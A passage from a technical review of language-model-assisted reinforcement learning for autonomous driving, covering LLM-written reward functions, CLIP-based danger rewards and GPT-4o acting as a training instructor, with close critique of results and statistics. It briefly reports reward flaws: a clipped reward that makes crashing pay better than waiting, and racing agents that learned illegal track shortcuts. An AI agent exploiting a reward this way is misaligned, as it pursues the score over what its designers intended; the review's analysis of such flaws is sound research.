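| 25 m/s, central, steady steering | 1.74 | 1 |
| Waiting behind a stopped car | −10 | −1 |
| Driving into the stopped car | −100 | −1 |

Inside the target speed range, the speed term alone exceeds 1, so swerving a metre off centre does not reduce the reward. A car that stays central and steady can receive full reward at 25 m/s (90 km/h). The most serious problem is that waiting for one step reduces the reward exactly as much as crashing.

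Suppose a stopped lorry blocks the road, a crash ends the episode, and the car receives −1 per step while it waits and 1 per step once the lorry moves. With a discount factor of 0.98, waiting k steps and then driving on is worth 100 × 0.98^k − 50, while crashing immediately is worth −1. If the wait lasts more than 35 steps, crashing has the higher return. Abouelazm and colleagues warned that hand-written rewards can favour crashing in this way, and here the language model wrote a reward function with the same flaw, which won a search that used human raters.

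The instructions to the language model may have encouraged the mistake, since they suggest normalising the reward to a range such as −1 to 1. The feedback would not have revealed it, because the loop reports each term's value before clipping and would show a collision penalty of −100. The best function from the automatic version has the same limits of −1 and 1. A crash and a speed below 4.5 m/s each give −1, and four bonuses worth up to 1 each are capped at a total of 1.

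The policy trained on the winning function evidently did not exploit all of this, or policies trained on other functions would have outperformed it. A crash still ends the positive rewards, which gives the policy an incentive to stay on the road wherever traffic keeps moving. The flaw would matter most in a long queue or at a blocked junction, and a search that contains few such scenes cannot penalise it.

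### Racing against GT Sophy

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues tested the approach at a much higher level of skill, in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. They compared their results with GT Sophy, Sony's champion-level racing agent, whose reward function experts had refined over a long period. They deliberately gave the language model a vague instruction, to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship".

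There was no ready-made measure of success, so a vision-language model judged the driving. In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote ten reward functions, a filter kept five, and a program trained an agent on each. GPT-4.1 then described up to three minutes of each agent's driving in 15-second segments, using video frames and the game's data. A language model read the descriptions and chose the better agent in each of the ten possible pairs. A statistical model turned those choices into a ranking, much as Elo does.

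The method used a small amount of skilled human work. In each round, one of the researchers watched the top agent and wrote a comment on it, for a total of four comments per complete search. The team had also taken care to name and annotate the game's variables clearly before giving them to the language model.

Each method ran ten times. Every final agent raced 100 times from last place against the game's 19 built-in drivers. An agent counted as valid if it spent no more time touching other cars or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy agents.

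| Method | Valid agents | Better average finish than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Five agents per round, with human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One agent per round, with human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Five agents per round, with a language model's comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The best agent finished an average of 243 m behind the leader, compared with 318 m for GT Sophy and 549 m for a human player with over 25 years' experience of the series. That is a strong result for a dozen-word instruction and four comments, but without the comments, seven of the ten agents broke the limits on contact or track boundaries.

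The limit on time off the track exists because some agents had learned to take illegal shortcuts. As with the clipped crash penalty, the reward allowed behaviour that nobody wanted. The researchers noticed the shortcuts because they watched the races. Their published placings average only the middle half of each agent's 100 races, ranked by performance. This is a fair way to compare typical pace, but any race that ended in a pile-up could drop out of the average.

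The vision-language model judged pairs almost as well as a person. It agreed with people who knew the game on 74% of pairs, while those people agreed with one another on 79%. When the model had only video, without the game's data, agreement fell to 63%. Guessing would give 50%.

The experiment also shows that GPT-4o reliably included the terms a reward function needed, and that its attempts differed mainly in how they weighted those terms. All 200 functions that Ma, Subramanian and colleagues analysed contained terms for collisions, track limits and progress, and 91% had one for smooth driving. By adjusting only the weights, the team could make nearly every function agree almost perfectly with the best one. Designers also had to choose the weights for Pang and colleagues' four-term reward.

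Adjusting the weights afterwards helped only partly. When the team retrained two poor agents with weights fitted to the best function, one improved, while the other finished higher in its races but collided more.

### The price of a search

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, say that getting good reward code this way takes human intervention, many queries to the language model, and repeated training. Training is usually the most demanding of the three. One REvolve search trains 16 × 7 = 112 policies. A full training run for GT Sophy takes about ten days on one high-end graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. The Gran Turismo searches shortened each candidate's training to a fifth of that, or about two days, but 20 candidates still take 40 days of machine time in total before the final agent's ten-day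 run begins. The candidates in a round can train in parallel, which shortens the search but does not reduce the total machine time.

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues tried to discard bad reward functions before using them for training, by checking whether each one ranked recorded drives in the same order as the judge had. The check needed about 100 past judgments to predict much better than chance, but each round of a search produced only ten, so the check probably contributed little.

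A large search also favors candidates that scored well by chance. Suppose 16 reward functions all produce policies with a true success rate of 80%, and each policy drives 100 test episodes. The standard error is 4 points, and the best of the 16 will on average appear to succeed about 87% of the time, although it is no better than the others. Repeating this for seven generations creates more chances for a lucky score. Fresh training runs and fresh episodes correct this particular error, and Eureka retrains each final function five times.

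They do not correct overfitting to the scenarios themselves. A reward function can survive because it suits one town, traffic density or set of roads, and REvolve's 135 steps in denser traffic look like an example. *DriveMind* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of REvolve by another team in CARLA, where success meant reaching the goal without a collision. Policies trained with REvolve succeeded in 83% of episodes, compared with 73% for the best hand-written reward tested and 63% for REvolve's automatic version. But across three training runs, REvolve's success rate had a standard deviation of 24 percentage points, against 5 for the hand-written reward. Two perfect runs and one that failed half the time would give that mean and spread. Wasif and colleagues were promoting a rival system, but variation this large is a concern regardless of who measured it.

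Human feedback has a different limit because raters can only judge what they see. They do sometimes choose safety over performance. When Ma, Liang and colleagues gave Eureka written comments on a simulated humanoid's running, most of 20 people who compared the videos preferred the resulting gait, which was slower but more stable. The danger there was visible in every stride, whereas a driving policy that crashes once every two hours looks good almost all the time. If REvolve's clips lasted 30 seconds each, the 25 comparisons for an average policy would cover at most 12.5 minutes of its driving, and there would be a 90% chance that no rater saw a crash. The search would then keep whichever policy looked smoothest and optimize later generations for smoothness.

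Despite these drawbacks, the finished car needs no language model on the road, and the reward function is a page of code that engineers can inspect. They can find the fault in REvolve's winning function by calculation, without driving the car, whereas a wrong score from a model that scores each action is hard to find among thousands of others. An engineer who found the fault could remove the final clip, rescale the terms and train again. This only helps if someone reads the code, and REvolve's search selected this function using videos.

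## A vision-language model that judges danger from camera images

Reward code can only use quantities the simulator provides, such as speed and distance. A pedestrian waiting on the pavement and one stepping off it may be equally far from the car, so a reward based on distance is the same for both. A vision-language model might detect the difference in a camera image. *DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) builds a reward on this idea, extending their earlier system, *VLM-RL* (2024).

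### From a picture to a number

Both systems use CLIP, a vision-language model with two encoders. One turns an image into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the other turns a sentence into a vector of the same length. Training on images paired with captions adjusts the encoders until the vectors for an image and its own caption point in similar directions, while those for mismatched pairs point in different ones. Both systems use a version trained on 2.32 billion pairs and keep it fixed while the driving policy trains.

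Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors v and w point the same way:

sim(v, w) = (v · w) / (‖v‖ ‖w‖)

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds the products, and the denominator divides out their lengths. The result is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors in opposite directions.

A robot's goal, such as a carrot in a bowl, looks like something in particular. Safe driving does not, so a single sentence gives CLIP little to match. VLM-RL instead uses a *contrasting language goal*, a pair of sentences describing a good and a bad outcome: "the road is clear with no car accidents" and "two cars have collided with each other on the road". The score is

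score = 0.5 · sim(image, clear) − 0.5 · sim(image, collided)

In practice these scores differ very little between scenes. VLM-RL cuts off everything outside the range from −0.03 to 0 and stretches what is left to run from 0 to 1. Here is an example with invented similarities and an invented maximum speed of 30 km/h:

| | Open road | Close behind a lorry |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to "clear" | 0.24 | 0.22 |
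| Similarity to "collided" | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Score | −0.005 | −0.025 |
| Stretched score | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Target speed | 25 km/h | 5 km/h |

### The score only sets a target speed

The last row of the table is the only way the picture affects the main driving reward. VLM-RL multiplies the stretched score by the maximum speed to get a target speed, and then computes

reward = (1 − |speed − target| / maximum) × centre × heading × stability

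The last three terms each range from 0 to 1 and measure how well the car stays near the lane centre, points along the road and avoids weaving. In the example, the speed term is 0.33 for a car doing 25 km/h close behind the lorry and 1 for a car doing 5 km/h. Because the terms are multiplied, a good speed cannot make up for leaving the lane, and nobody has to choose weights, as they would if the terms were added.

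Under this formula, a car that matches its target speed earns the full speed term whether the scene looks clear or dangerous. The picture therefore encourages the policy to slow down in dangerous-looking scenes, but does not directly encourage it to avoid them. *VLM-RL* includes a proof that training moves the policy towards scenes that resemble the good sentence, but the proof covers the raw score, not this product.

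### When a larger model looks at the scene

VLM-RL's two sentences mention only roads and cars. DriveVLM-RL uses the same sentences to score a top-down picture of the surroundings at every frame, and adds a second path for other road users. There, a fast object detector, YOLOv8, searches the front camera image for people, bicycles, motorcycles and eight kinds of animal. If it finds one, Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision-language model that answers in text, receives the last few frames and describes the risk, for example "a pedestrian is crossing the road ahead". CLIP then scores the camera image using this description in place of the collision sentence. DriveVLM-RL adds this score to the first, and the total sets the target speed as before.

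Qwen's prompt lists ten descriptions, and the program looks for an exact match to one of them in Qwen's answer. The trigger depends on the type of object and not on its distance, so a pedestrian far away on the pavement activates it but a stopped lorry in the car's own lane does not. Two of the ten descriptions are for a construction zone and an obstacle, but Qwen can only choose them if a person, a bicycle, a motorcycle or an animal is also in view. Huang and colleagues describe a demonstration on a recording from a real car in which the trigger fires when an obstacle enters the region ahead, but their published rule does not include that condition.

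In four sample drives, between 11% and 66% of frames set off the trigger, depending on how busy the street was. Qwen labels only about one frame per second, so the simulator does not wait for it. The training program stores each step with a blank reward, which a separate process fills in later.

After training, the developers discard the detector, CLIP and Qwen. The remaining policy takes in the top-down picture, the car's speed and controls, and the next 15 points of the route, and it never used the camera. CARLA draws the top-down picture from the exact positions of everything in the simulation. A real car would need a perception system to supply that picture, and these simulator tests do not include that system's errors.

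### Results in mixed traffic

Huang and colleagues trained the policy with SAC in CARLA's Town 2, among 20 cars, 20 pedestrians, 20 motorcycles and 20 bicycles. They retrained 11 other methods in the same traffic: four with hand-written rewards, two with reward functions from REvolve, and five with vision-language rewards, including VLM-RL. Two of the methods with hand-written rewards are Chen-SAC, whose reward balances speed against collisions, lane keeping and steering, and ChatScene-PPO, whose reward favours smooth driving.

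Each method had three training runs, and each resulting policy drove ten fixed routes. Success means reaching the destination. A drive ends early if the car hits something, strays more than 3 m from the lane centre or barely moves for 90 seconds.

| Method | Success | Collisions per drive | Mean speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen-SAC | 50% | 0.50 | 16.0 km/h |
| ChatScene-PPO | 40% | 0.60 | 6.1 km/h |
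| REvolve | 40% | 0.60 | 10.3 km/h |
| VLM-RL | 40% | 0.10 | 10.1 km/h |
| DriveVLM-RL | 57% | 0.20 | 1.8 km/h |

DriveVLM-RL had the highest success rate but twice as many collisions as VLM-RL. Both comparisons rest on few drives. The success rates correspond to 17 of 30 drives for DriveVLM-RL and 12 of 30 for VLM-RL, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −8 to +42 percentage points. The collision rates correspond to six crashes for DriveVLM-RL and three for VLM-RL. The published average and spread of DriveVLM-RL's collision rate are consistent with three policies that crashed in zero, one and five of their ten drives, so collisions varied widely between training runs. Its published impact speed is consistent with two runs at about 0 km/h and one at about 5 km/h, and a run without a crash appears to count as zero.

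DriveVLM-RL's training results are also mixed. By the end of training, 19% of its episodes included a collision, compared with 41% of VLM-RL's, but it had slightly more collisions per kilometre (1.61 against 1.50). REvolve's automatic version had the fewest per kilometre, at 0.81.

Many drives failed without a crash. VLM-RL neither arrived nor crashed in half of its test drives, and DriveVLM-RL in about a quarter, so those cars must have got stuck or left the lane. Even on empty roads, DriveVLM-RL failed in 30% of drives, compared with 10% for ChatScene-PPO. VLM-RL had succeeded in 93% of drives in its original tests, where the only traffic was cars, and in every drive on empty roads. In the new tests it succeeded in 77% of drives on empty roads, so the added pedestrians and cyclists cannot explain the whole drop.

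In four towns not used in training, DriveVLM-RL reached its destination in 5.8% of drives on average, compared with 6.8% for VLM-RL and 14.3% for ChatScene-PPO. It had the lowest impact speed in all four towns, averaging 4.9 km/h compared with about 11 km/h for each of the other two. The lower impact speed is the best evidence in its favour, and would be expected from a reward that mainly trains a car to slow down.

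### Taking away the collision penalty

According to the abstract of *DriveVLM-RL*, the policy keeps collision rates low "through semantic risk reasoning alone" when crashes carry no penalty. To test this, Huang and colleagues retrained three methods without a direct penalty for collisions. Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist did not end the episode, but hitting a car or lorry did. DriveVLM-RL's remaining reward is never negative, so ending the episode still acts as a penalty, and only the collisions with pedestrians and riders test the claim.

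During training, DriveVLM-RL's policies hit an average of 476 vulnerable road users, compared with 556 for ChatScene-PPO and 608 for VLM-RL. The standard deviation across DriveVLM-RL's three runs was 176, which is larger than the difference between its average and either of the others. At the end of training, 27% of its episodes still included such a collision, compared with 33% and 34% for the other two. The policy may have learned something about vulnerable road users from the camera images, but far too little to replace a penalty for hitting them.

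On the test routes, DriveVLM-RL succeeded in 50% of drives and ChatScene-PPO in 47%, a difference of one drive in 30. DriveVLM-RL again had the lowest collision speed, at 0.7 km/h, compared with 3.9 km/h for ChatScene-PPO and 4.6 km/h for VLM-RL.

### DriveMind's different trigger

DriveMind, by Wasif and colleagues, calls a small text-generating model when a scene looks unfamiliar, regardless of which objects it contains. The system compares the CLIP vector of the current top-down image with stored vectors of recent images. If even the nearest is too far away, the model writes two new sentences, one describing the present hazard and one describing the ideal outcome. One published pair is "Close tailgater risks rear-end crash" and "Slow gently and maintain safe gap". The second sentence is an instruction, so it is unclear what an image resembling it would look like. An unfamiliar scene is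 also not necessarily dangerous, and Wasif and colleagues acknowledge that their trigger may miss hazards that develop slowly.

They report a 97% success rate in Town 2, against 93% for VLM-RL. If both teams drove ten routes with three policies each, that gap is one drive in 30. Their average scores for all 14 rival methods, including REvolve, are identical to those in *VLM-RL*, so they probably took them from that paper. They also scored 10,000 scenes from real dashboard cameras and found that the scores were spread similarly to those from the simulator, but they did not check whether the dangerous scenes got the low scores.

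### How much comes from the picture

A single picture can show the gap to a vehicle ahead, but not how fast that gap is closing. With a lorry 30 m ahead, the top-down picture is the same whether the car is closing in at 5 m/s or not at all, so the score and the target speed are also the same. Qwen receives several frames and could detect movement, but its ten descriptions contain no distances or speeds, and lorries do not trigger it. *Found-RL* (2026) reports a related weakness in CLIP, which is poor at perceiving continuous quantities, and compensates by adding the car's speed category and navigation command to the text.

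Driving performance clearly depends heavily on the other reward terms. Four of the vision-language rewards that Huang and colleagues tested rely on similarity alone, and cars trained with them hardly moved and never reached a destination. In the earlier tests in *VLM-RL*, adding a speed bonus to one of these rewards, LORD, raised its success rate from 0 to 67%. DriveMind's success rate fell from 97% to 0 without the terms for speed, lane position, heading and stability, and to 67% without the contrast between its two sentences. The image-based reward does seem to help in DriveMind, but only once the car has learned to drive from the other terms.

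DriveVLM-RL's own ablations, in which the developers remove one component at a time, are harder to interpret because each comes from a single training run:

| Version | Success | Collisions per drive |
|---|---|---|
| Full system, three runs | 57% | 0.20 |
| Second path scores the top-down picture instead of the camera image | 43% | 0.31 |
| Qwen describes every frame, with no trigger | 30% | 0.50 |
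| Similarity scores only, no vehicle-state terms | 40% | 0.10 |

The full system's three policies appear to have succeeded in 40, 60 and 70% of drives, so only the version without a trigger falls outside their range. Huang and colleagues blame its result on noisy descriptions of routine frames and a growing backlog of unlabelled steps. They explain the last row by saying that the car can collect its reward by staying nearly still, but it averaged 14.0 km/h, close to the full system's 14.5 km/h. The last row's result also conflicts with the failure of the four similarity-only rewards, and it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

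Replacing the target speed with a constant would show directly what the picture contributes, but no published version of DriveVLM-RL does this. An experiment in *VLM-RL* unintentionally approximates this test. The smallest CLIP model's score stayed nearly flat, at about −0.02, while two cars collided, so its target speed can hardly have changed. The policy trained with that model still completed about as many routes as the one trained with the largest model, though more slowly. The picture may have even less influence in DriveVLM-RL. Huang and colleagues give an example score range of −0.1 to 0.2, ten times as wide as VLM-RL's, so a change of 0.01 in the score would move the target speed by a thirtieth of the maximum instead of a third.

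A warning also has to come before the crash. The largest CLIP model's score dropped sharply in the same side collision, but only during the collision. *VLM-RL* also shows a rear-end crash in which the score falls as the car approaches, which is more encouraging, though it is only one example. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, looked for such warnings systematically with a simulated racing car on a walled track. None of their CLIP signals rose in the 1 to 40 steps before a collision. Their result does not carry over directly to DriveVLM-RL, because they used different pictures and sentences and did not use Qwen.

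Tetteh and Fleming also trained policies with a CLIP bonus in MetaDrive and counted the episodes with more than four times the permitted collision cost. The bonus cut their share from 31.6% to 19.4% in the hardest setting but raised it from 14.0% to 32.7% in the easiest. The improvement in the hardest setting may have come partly from driving less, since 28.6% of episodes with the bonus had no collision cost but almost no driving reward, compared with 5.2% without it.

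## A language model that acts as driving instructor during training

A reward measures how good an action was but does not show which action would have been better. A policy that gets a low reward for staying behind a lorry still has to discover the alternatives by trying them. A human instructor would name the right action and grab the wheel if the pupil was about to hit something. Pang and colleagues' system, LGDRL (LLM-guided deep reinforcement learning), gives both jobs to GPT-4o, a general-purpose model OpenAI released in 2024.

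At every decision in training, a program sends GPT-4o a description of the lanes, the nearby vehicles and the target, with instructions to reason step by step and then name one of the five meta-actions. If the reply has the wrong format, the program queries the model again. The driving policy consists of an actor network, which gives each meta-action a probability, and a critic network, which estimates the return from each. GPT-4o is not used after training.

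### Staying close to the instructor

LGDRL limits how far the actor's probabilities may stray from the instructor's choice. It measures the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities, π and e, with their average, m:

JS = ½·Σ π·log₂(π/m) + ½·Σ e·log₂(e/m)

The result runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for no overlap. If GPT-4o is certain of one action, e gives that action a probability of 1. If the policy gives the same action a probability p, the formula reduces to

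JS = 1 + ½·[p·log₂ p − (1 + p)·log₂(1 + p)]

| Probability the policy gives to the instructor's action | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 (an even spread over five actions) | 0.61 |
| 0 | 1 |

Pang and colleagues set the tolerance at 0.1. At that tolerance, a policy that differed from GPT-4o by the same amount in every state would have to give GPT-4o's choice a probability of at least 0.81.

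A multiplier, λ, enforces the limit. The actor learns to maximise the estimated return minus λ times the divergence, and each update changes λ in proportion to the divergence minus 0.1. A divergence of 0.24 therefore raises λ, which penalises disagreement more heavily, while a divergence of 0.05 lowers λ and gives the reward more weight.

The limit applies to the average over many states, so a policy can differ completely from GPT-4o in one state out of ten as long as it matches GPT-4o exactly in the other nine.

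### Grabbing the wheel

GPT-4o can also replace the policy's action during training, but only in randomly selected episodes and only when a time to collision (TTC) falls below a threshold. If the policy chooses to change lanes, the program checks the TTC with the vehicles ahead and behind in the new lane. For the other three actions, it checks the TTC with those in the current lane.

The rule runs the same check whether the policy chooses to speed up or slow down, so even braking behind a lorry that is too close counts as dangerous and hands control to GPT-4o. The program never checks GPT-4o's own choice. In a selected episode, once the car is too close to another vehicle in its lane, the policy keeps control only if it chooses to change into a lane with enough room.

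### Ninety per cent of a short drive

The test takes place in highway-env, with 30 other vehicles on a four-lane road. The car starts in the leftmost lane at 20 m/s and has 20 seconds to reach a point 500 m ahead in the rightmost lane. Success means arriving in time without a collision. The car has to average 25 m/s, so a policy can't succeed by driving slowly.

Pang and colleagues trained each method five times, for 500 episodes, and tested it for 50 episodes without GPT-4o. All the baselines use SAC, and those with an instructor use the same one.

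| Method | Use of the instructor | Success | Collision | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGDRL | Limit on divergence, takeovers | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| SAC+BC | Imitation term for the actor, takeovers | 58% | 38% | 4% |
| SAC+Demo | Demonstrations recorded before training | 52% | 24% | 24% |
| SAC+RP | Reward penalty for each takeover | 38% | 24% | 38% |
| Plain SAC | None | 8% | 26% | 66% |

LGDRL's lead is too large to come from luck in the test episodes. Its success rate is less certain, since 45 successes in 50 episodes are compatible with a true rate between about 79% and 96%. The five crashes happened in at most 1,000 seconds of driving, an average of at least one every 200 seconds.

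Plain SAC is a weak baseline, partly because every method used a discount factor of 0.9. The published takeover counts imply about 50 decisions per episode, so at the start of a drive the arrival reward is discounted to 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of its full value. Reaching the target therefore adds almost nothing to the return at that point, and two-thirds of plain SAC's drives ended with neither a crash nor an arrival. GPT-4o's prompt describes the target, so some of the gain may come from guiding the policy toward a target that the discounted reward gives it little incentive to reach. A discount factor of 0.98 would have preserved 36% of the arrival reward without extra computation.

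LGDRL matched plain SAC's best return after 218 episodes, which Pang and colleagues describe as a 95% improvement in efficiency. Training lasted only 500 episodes, so this must mean that plain SAC took 95% more episodes, or about 425, and that LGDRL roughly halved the number. By the same calculation, SAC+BC took about 471 episodes to reach its best return, which LGDRL matched after 321.

Training in fewer episodes does not necessarily take less time, because GPT-4o took an average of 3.72 seconds per decision. At that rate, using it for every decision in one training run would take about 27 hours. The trained policy takes 0.01 seconds per decision.

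The 90% figure comes from the December 2024 preprint. The abstract of the journal version, *Large language model guided deep reinforcement learning* (Pang, Wang and Li, 2026), omits it and refers only to "superior driving performance". The project page, now titled *Large Language Model Guided Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe Decision Making*, still gives 90%. The abstract's new wording is not evidence of a different result.

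### Too much help

Pang and colleagues also let GPT-4o take over in every episode rather than in a random selection of them. This raised the steady return during training from about 6 to about 10, but in the tests the policy succeeded in 44% of episodes and crashed in the other 56%, more than twice as often as plain SAC.

The high training return came from the student policy and GPT-4o acting together. GPT-4o chose 62% of the actions early in training and still chose 38% at the end, compared with about 30% and 10% when it could intervene only in selected episodes. Pang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of exploration. When GPT-4o takes over every time the policy's choice fails the TTC check, the policy rarely experiences the consequences of its bad choices in tight traffic, so its critic has little data from which to learn that they are bad.

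Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, derive a bound that fits this result. It limits the gap between the situations a student meets in training and those it would meet alone:

gap ≤ β · γ/(1 − γ) · (average difference between student and teacher)

Here β is the share of takeovers, weighted by how much the teacher and student differ at the time. The bound is looser when there are more takeovers or when the student hasn't learned to act like its teacher. The gap can be small even when the bound is loose, but the 56% collision rate suggests that the gap wasn't small.

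In theory, takeovers need not do lasting harm, because they change the experience a policy learns from but not its objective. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) proves that SAC keeps its convergence guarantee under its form of language-model intervention. That guarantee covers only where learning eventually ends up, so it offers little assurance about a policy after 500 episodes.

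The ablation suggests that the agent learns from GPT-4o through the divergence limit. Removing the limit but keeping the same takeovers lowered the average return by about 3.8. Nearly all of the difference came from episodes in which GPT-4o could not step in, where the gap was about 4.5. When GPT-4o could step in, the two versions did about equally well.

### A teacher that leaves early

*TeLL-Drive* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model, GPT-4o-mini, for only the first 10% of training, and also gives it more information.

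The prompt contains a measure of risk for crossing paths, where the usual TTC does not apply. It compares when two vehicles would reach the point where their paths cross. If one car is 20 m from that point and another is 30 m away, both travelling at 10 m/s, they arrive after 2 and 3 seconds and miss each other by one second. The published pseudocode instead computes the time at which the two vehicles are closest. Even cars that pass 50 m apart have a time of closest approach, so that time alone is a poor measure of danger.

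The prompt also includes three similar scenes from a memory of 20, with what the car did and how it turned out. After a risky drive, GPT-4o-mini analyses the mistake and the program stores the correction. The program finds similar scenes by cosine similarity, which ignores vector length. If every distance and speed in a scene doubles, the new scene is still rated almost identical to the original, although the car needs four times the distance to brake and has only twice the gap.

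GPT-4o-mini, the teacher, supplies an action without probabilities, so part of the student's network learns to predict the teacher's choice as a set of probabilities. An attention mechanism learns how to combine this prediction with the student's own interpretation of the scene. Early in training, a limit on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, keeps the student close to the teacher, and this limit is later loosened. The part that imitates the teacher remains in the network after GPT-4o-mini is removed, but reward-driven training can change how the student uses it.

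Xu and colleagues tested the result on three tasks in highway-env, without stating their criterion for success:

| Task | TeLL-Drive | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Left turn at a junction without signals | 88% | 74% |
| Merging from a ramp | 91% | 83% |
| Four-lane highway | 100% | 88% |

The systems compared with TeLL-Drive include DiLu, in which a language model drives by itself and takes about 4 to 6 seconds per decision, while TeLL-Drive's student takes 0.004 seconds or less. A comparison with the same attention-based student trained without a teacher shows more clearly what GPT-4o-mini contributed as the teacher. It raised the final reward at the junction and on the ramp, but on the highway all versions reached similar rewards. The student had a higher success rate than its teacher in all three tasks.

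They then tested the policy on the left turn in a real car at Tongji University's test site. The traffic was simulated, and a computer combined it with data from the car's sensors. In one published case, the car slowed for an oncoming vehicle, let it pass and cleared the junction. In the other, it went first and a simulated vehicle stopped for it. The cases show that the policy can run on a vehicle's hardware in real time. They are weak evidence of safety, because a policy that succeeds in 88% of attempts would complete two in a row 77% of the time. The second case also depended on the simulated vehicle giving way.

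### What a wrong instructor costs

LGDRL's limit stays at 0.1 throughout training, so GPT-4o's mistakes can hold the policy back until the end. How strongly they do so follows from the actor's objective. Suppose GPT-4o is certain of a bad action, and the best alternative would bring Δ more return. The actor gains most by giving the bad action a probability of

p = 1 / (2^(2Δ/λ) − 1), or 1 if the formula gives more than 1

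The actor copies the mistake every time if the alternative is better by less than half of λ, a third of the time if it is better by λ, and about 7% of the time if it is better by 2λ. It therefore avoids most large mistakes, provided the critic has learned how large they are. Pang and colleagues describe their trained policy as choosing the action with the highest estimated value, which would let it avoid some isolated mistakes. But those estimates also include the penalty for disagreeing with GPT-4o later in the drive.

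The size of λ depends on how often the instructor is wrong. If GPT-4o errs in 5% of states, a student that disagrees with it only in those states has an average divergence of 0.05. This is within the limit, so λ falls. If GPT-4o errs in 20% of states, the same student's average divergence is 0.2, which exceeds the limit, so λ keeps rising until the student copies some of GPT-4o's errors. Language models' measured error rates on driving questions are therefore very important to this method.

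Pang and colleagues do not report how often GPT-4o completes the task alone, so it is unclear whether their student surpassed it. They treat closeness to GPT-4o as evidence of good teaching. In one test drive, LGDRL's average divergence from GPT-4o was 0.12, which they report as 30% lower than plain SAC's. That implies a divergence of about 0.17 for plain SAC, which had no instructor and fails 92% of the time, so agreement with the instructor seems a poor guide to driving ability.

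Xue and colleagues study the same problem with takeovers. In their example, a student tries to overtake a slow vehicle, while a cautious teacher would stay behind it. If the teacher takes over whenever the two disagree, the car never overtakes, and the student never learns whether overtaking would have worked. They prove that under this rule, the return of the shared driving can't exceed the teacher's own by more than a fixed margin.

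Their alternative, TS2C, compares the estimated values of the teacher's and student's actions. Several networks, trained on the teacher's driving, produce these estimates. The teacher takes over if its own action is worth over ε more than the student's on average, or if the estimates for the student's action vary too much, which suggests an unfamiliar situation. Suppose ε is 2, the teacher would follow the car ahead and the student would overtake. If following is worth 18 and overtaking 20, with little variation between the estimates, the student may overtake. If overtaking is worth only 12 because a van is coming up in the next lane, the teacher takes over. In theory, this method doesn't cap the return, and guarantees that it is at most ε/(1 − γ) below the teacher's. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.98, that is 5 points.

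In MetaDrive, Xue and colleagues trained students with good, mediocre and poor teachers, using four seeds each. Students trained with the takeover method TS2C performed similarly with all three teachers, while those trained with two older takeover methods did much worse with the weaker teachers. None of the teachers was a language model. Learning the value of a teacher's actions first requires data from its driving. If GPT-4o were the teacher, 10,000 decisions at 3.72 seconds each would take over 10 hours.

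*Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies a similar principle to imitation. An expert takes over when a learned estimate of danger is high, but the expert's example gets extra weight only if the expert's action has a higher estimated value than the policy's. Both methods use the reward to correct the instructor, so the quality of the reward limits how well they work.

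LSA-DQN (Ren and Xing, 2026) also limits the damage from language-model errors, by using the model to sort training examples instead of suggesting actions. The method sorts clear cases with simple physics and uses the language model only for ambiguous ones. When the policy learns from the sorted examples, conservative Q-learning lowers the estimated value of actions that the data do not support, and a further penalty teaches the policy an explicit boundary between safe and unsafe choices. A wrong answer from the language model therefore mislabels one ambiguous example but does not directly endanger the car.

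Ren and Xing report a collision rate of 0.9% on simulated highways. That rate is for the whole system, which also includes an attention network for interpreting traffic, so it does not show how much the language model contributed.

### How much a simple rule could do

In LGDRL, a time-to-collision (TTC) rule triggers each takeover and GPT-4o chooses the action. The rule uses exact positions and speeds from the simulator and would work just as well with a different instructor. The rule can't account for the whole gain, because SAC+BC also had takeovers and succeeded in only 58% of episodes. But Pang and colleagues did not test whether a few lines of code could replace GPT-4o. In the drive they analyse in detail, GPT-4o's important decisions were three moves to the right, each when the right-hand lane was fairly clear, and a programmer could write that as a rule.

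*A Rule-Guided Distributional Soft Actor–Critic Algorithm for Safe Lane-Changing* (2026) tests an instructor of this kind, with no language model. The hand-written controller brakes when the vehicle ahead is too close and changes lane with a fixed turn of the wheel. Its driving supplies all of the training examples at first, then 90% of them, falling gradually to 30%. A separate filter predicts the movements of nearby vehicles and blocks actions that would lead to a collision, both in training and afterwards. Success in low-speed CARLA traffic means reaching the target lane:

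| Version | Ordinary lane change | Merging |
|---|---|---|
| No instructor | 83.56% | 74.26% |
| With hand-written instructor | 86.11% | 77.36% |
| With instructor and filter | 88.45% | 79.45% |

The instructor and the filter each add 2 to 3 points. With 1,000 test episodes per version, chance could produce a difference of about 3 points, so only the combined gain is reasonably secure. (Rates from 1,000 episodes should also have only one decimal place, so the averages must come from a different number of episodes.) These gains are much smaller than LGDRL's, but the policy without an instructor was already succeeding in most episodes, so the comparison is not evidence that a language model would have taught it better.

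*SARAD* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the parts. A DQN normally explores by choosing random actions, and SARAD replaces these with suggestions from Qwen-Plus, a language model made by Alibaba. The DQN then never tries an action that neither Qwen-Plus nor its own current estimates favour, so a mistakenly low estimate for that action can persist. A second program predicts whether a suggestion will cause a collision, and hand-written safety rules take over if the predicted risk is high.

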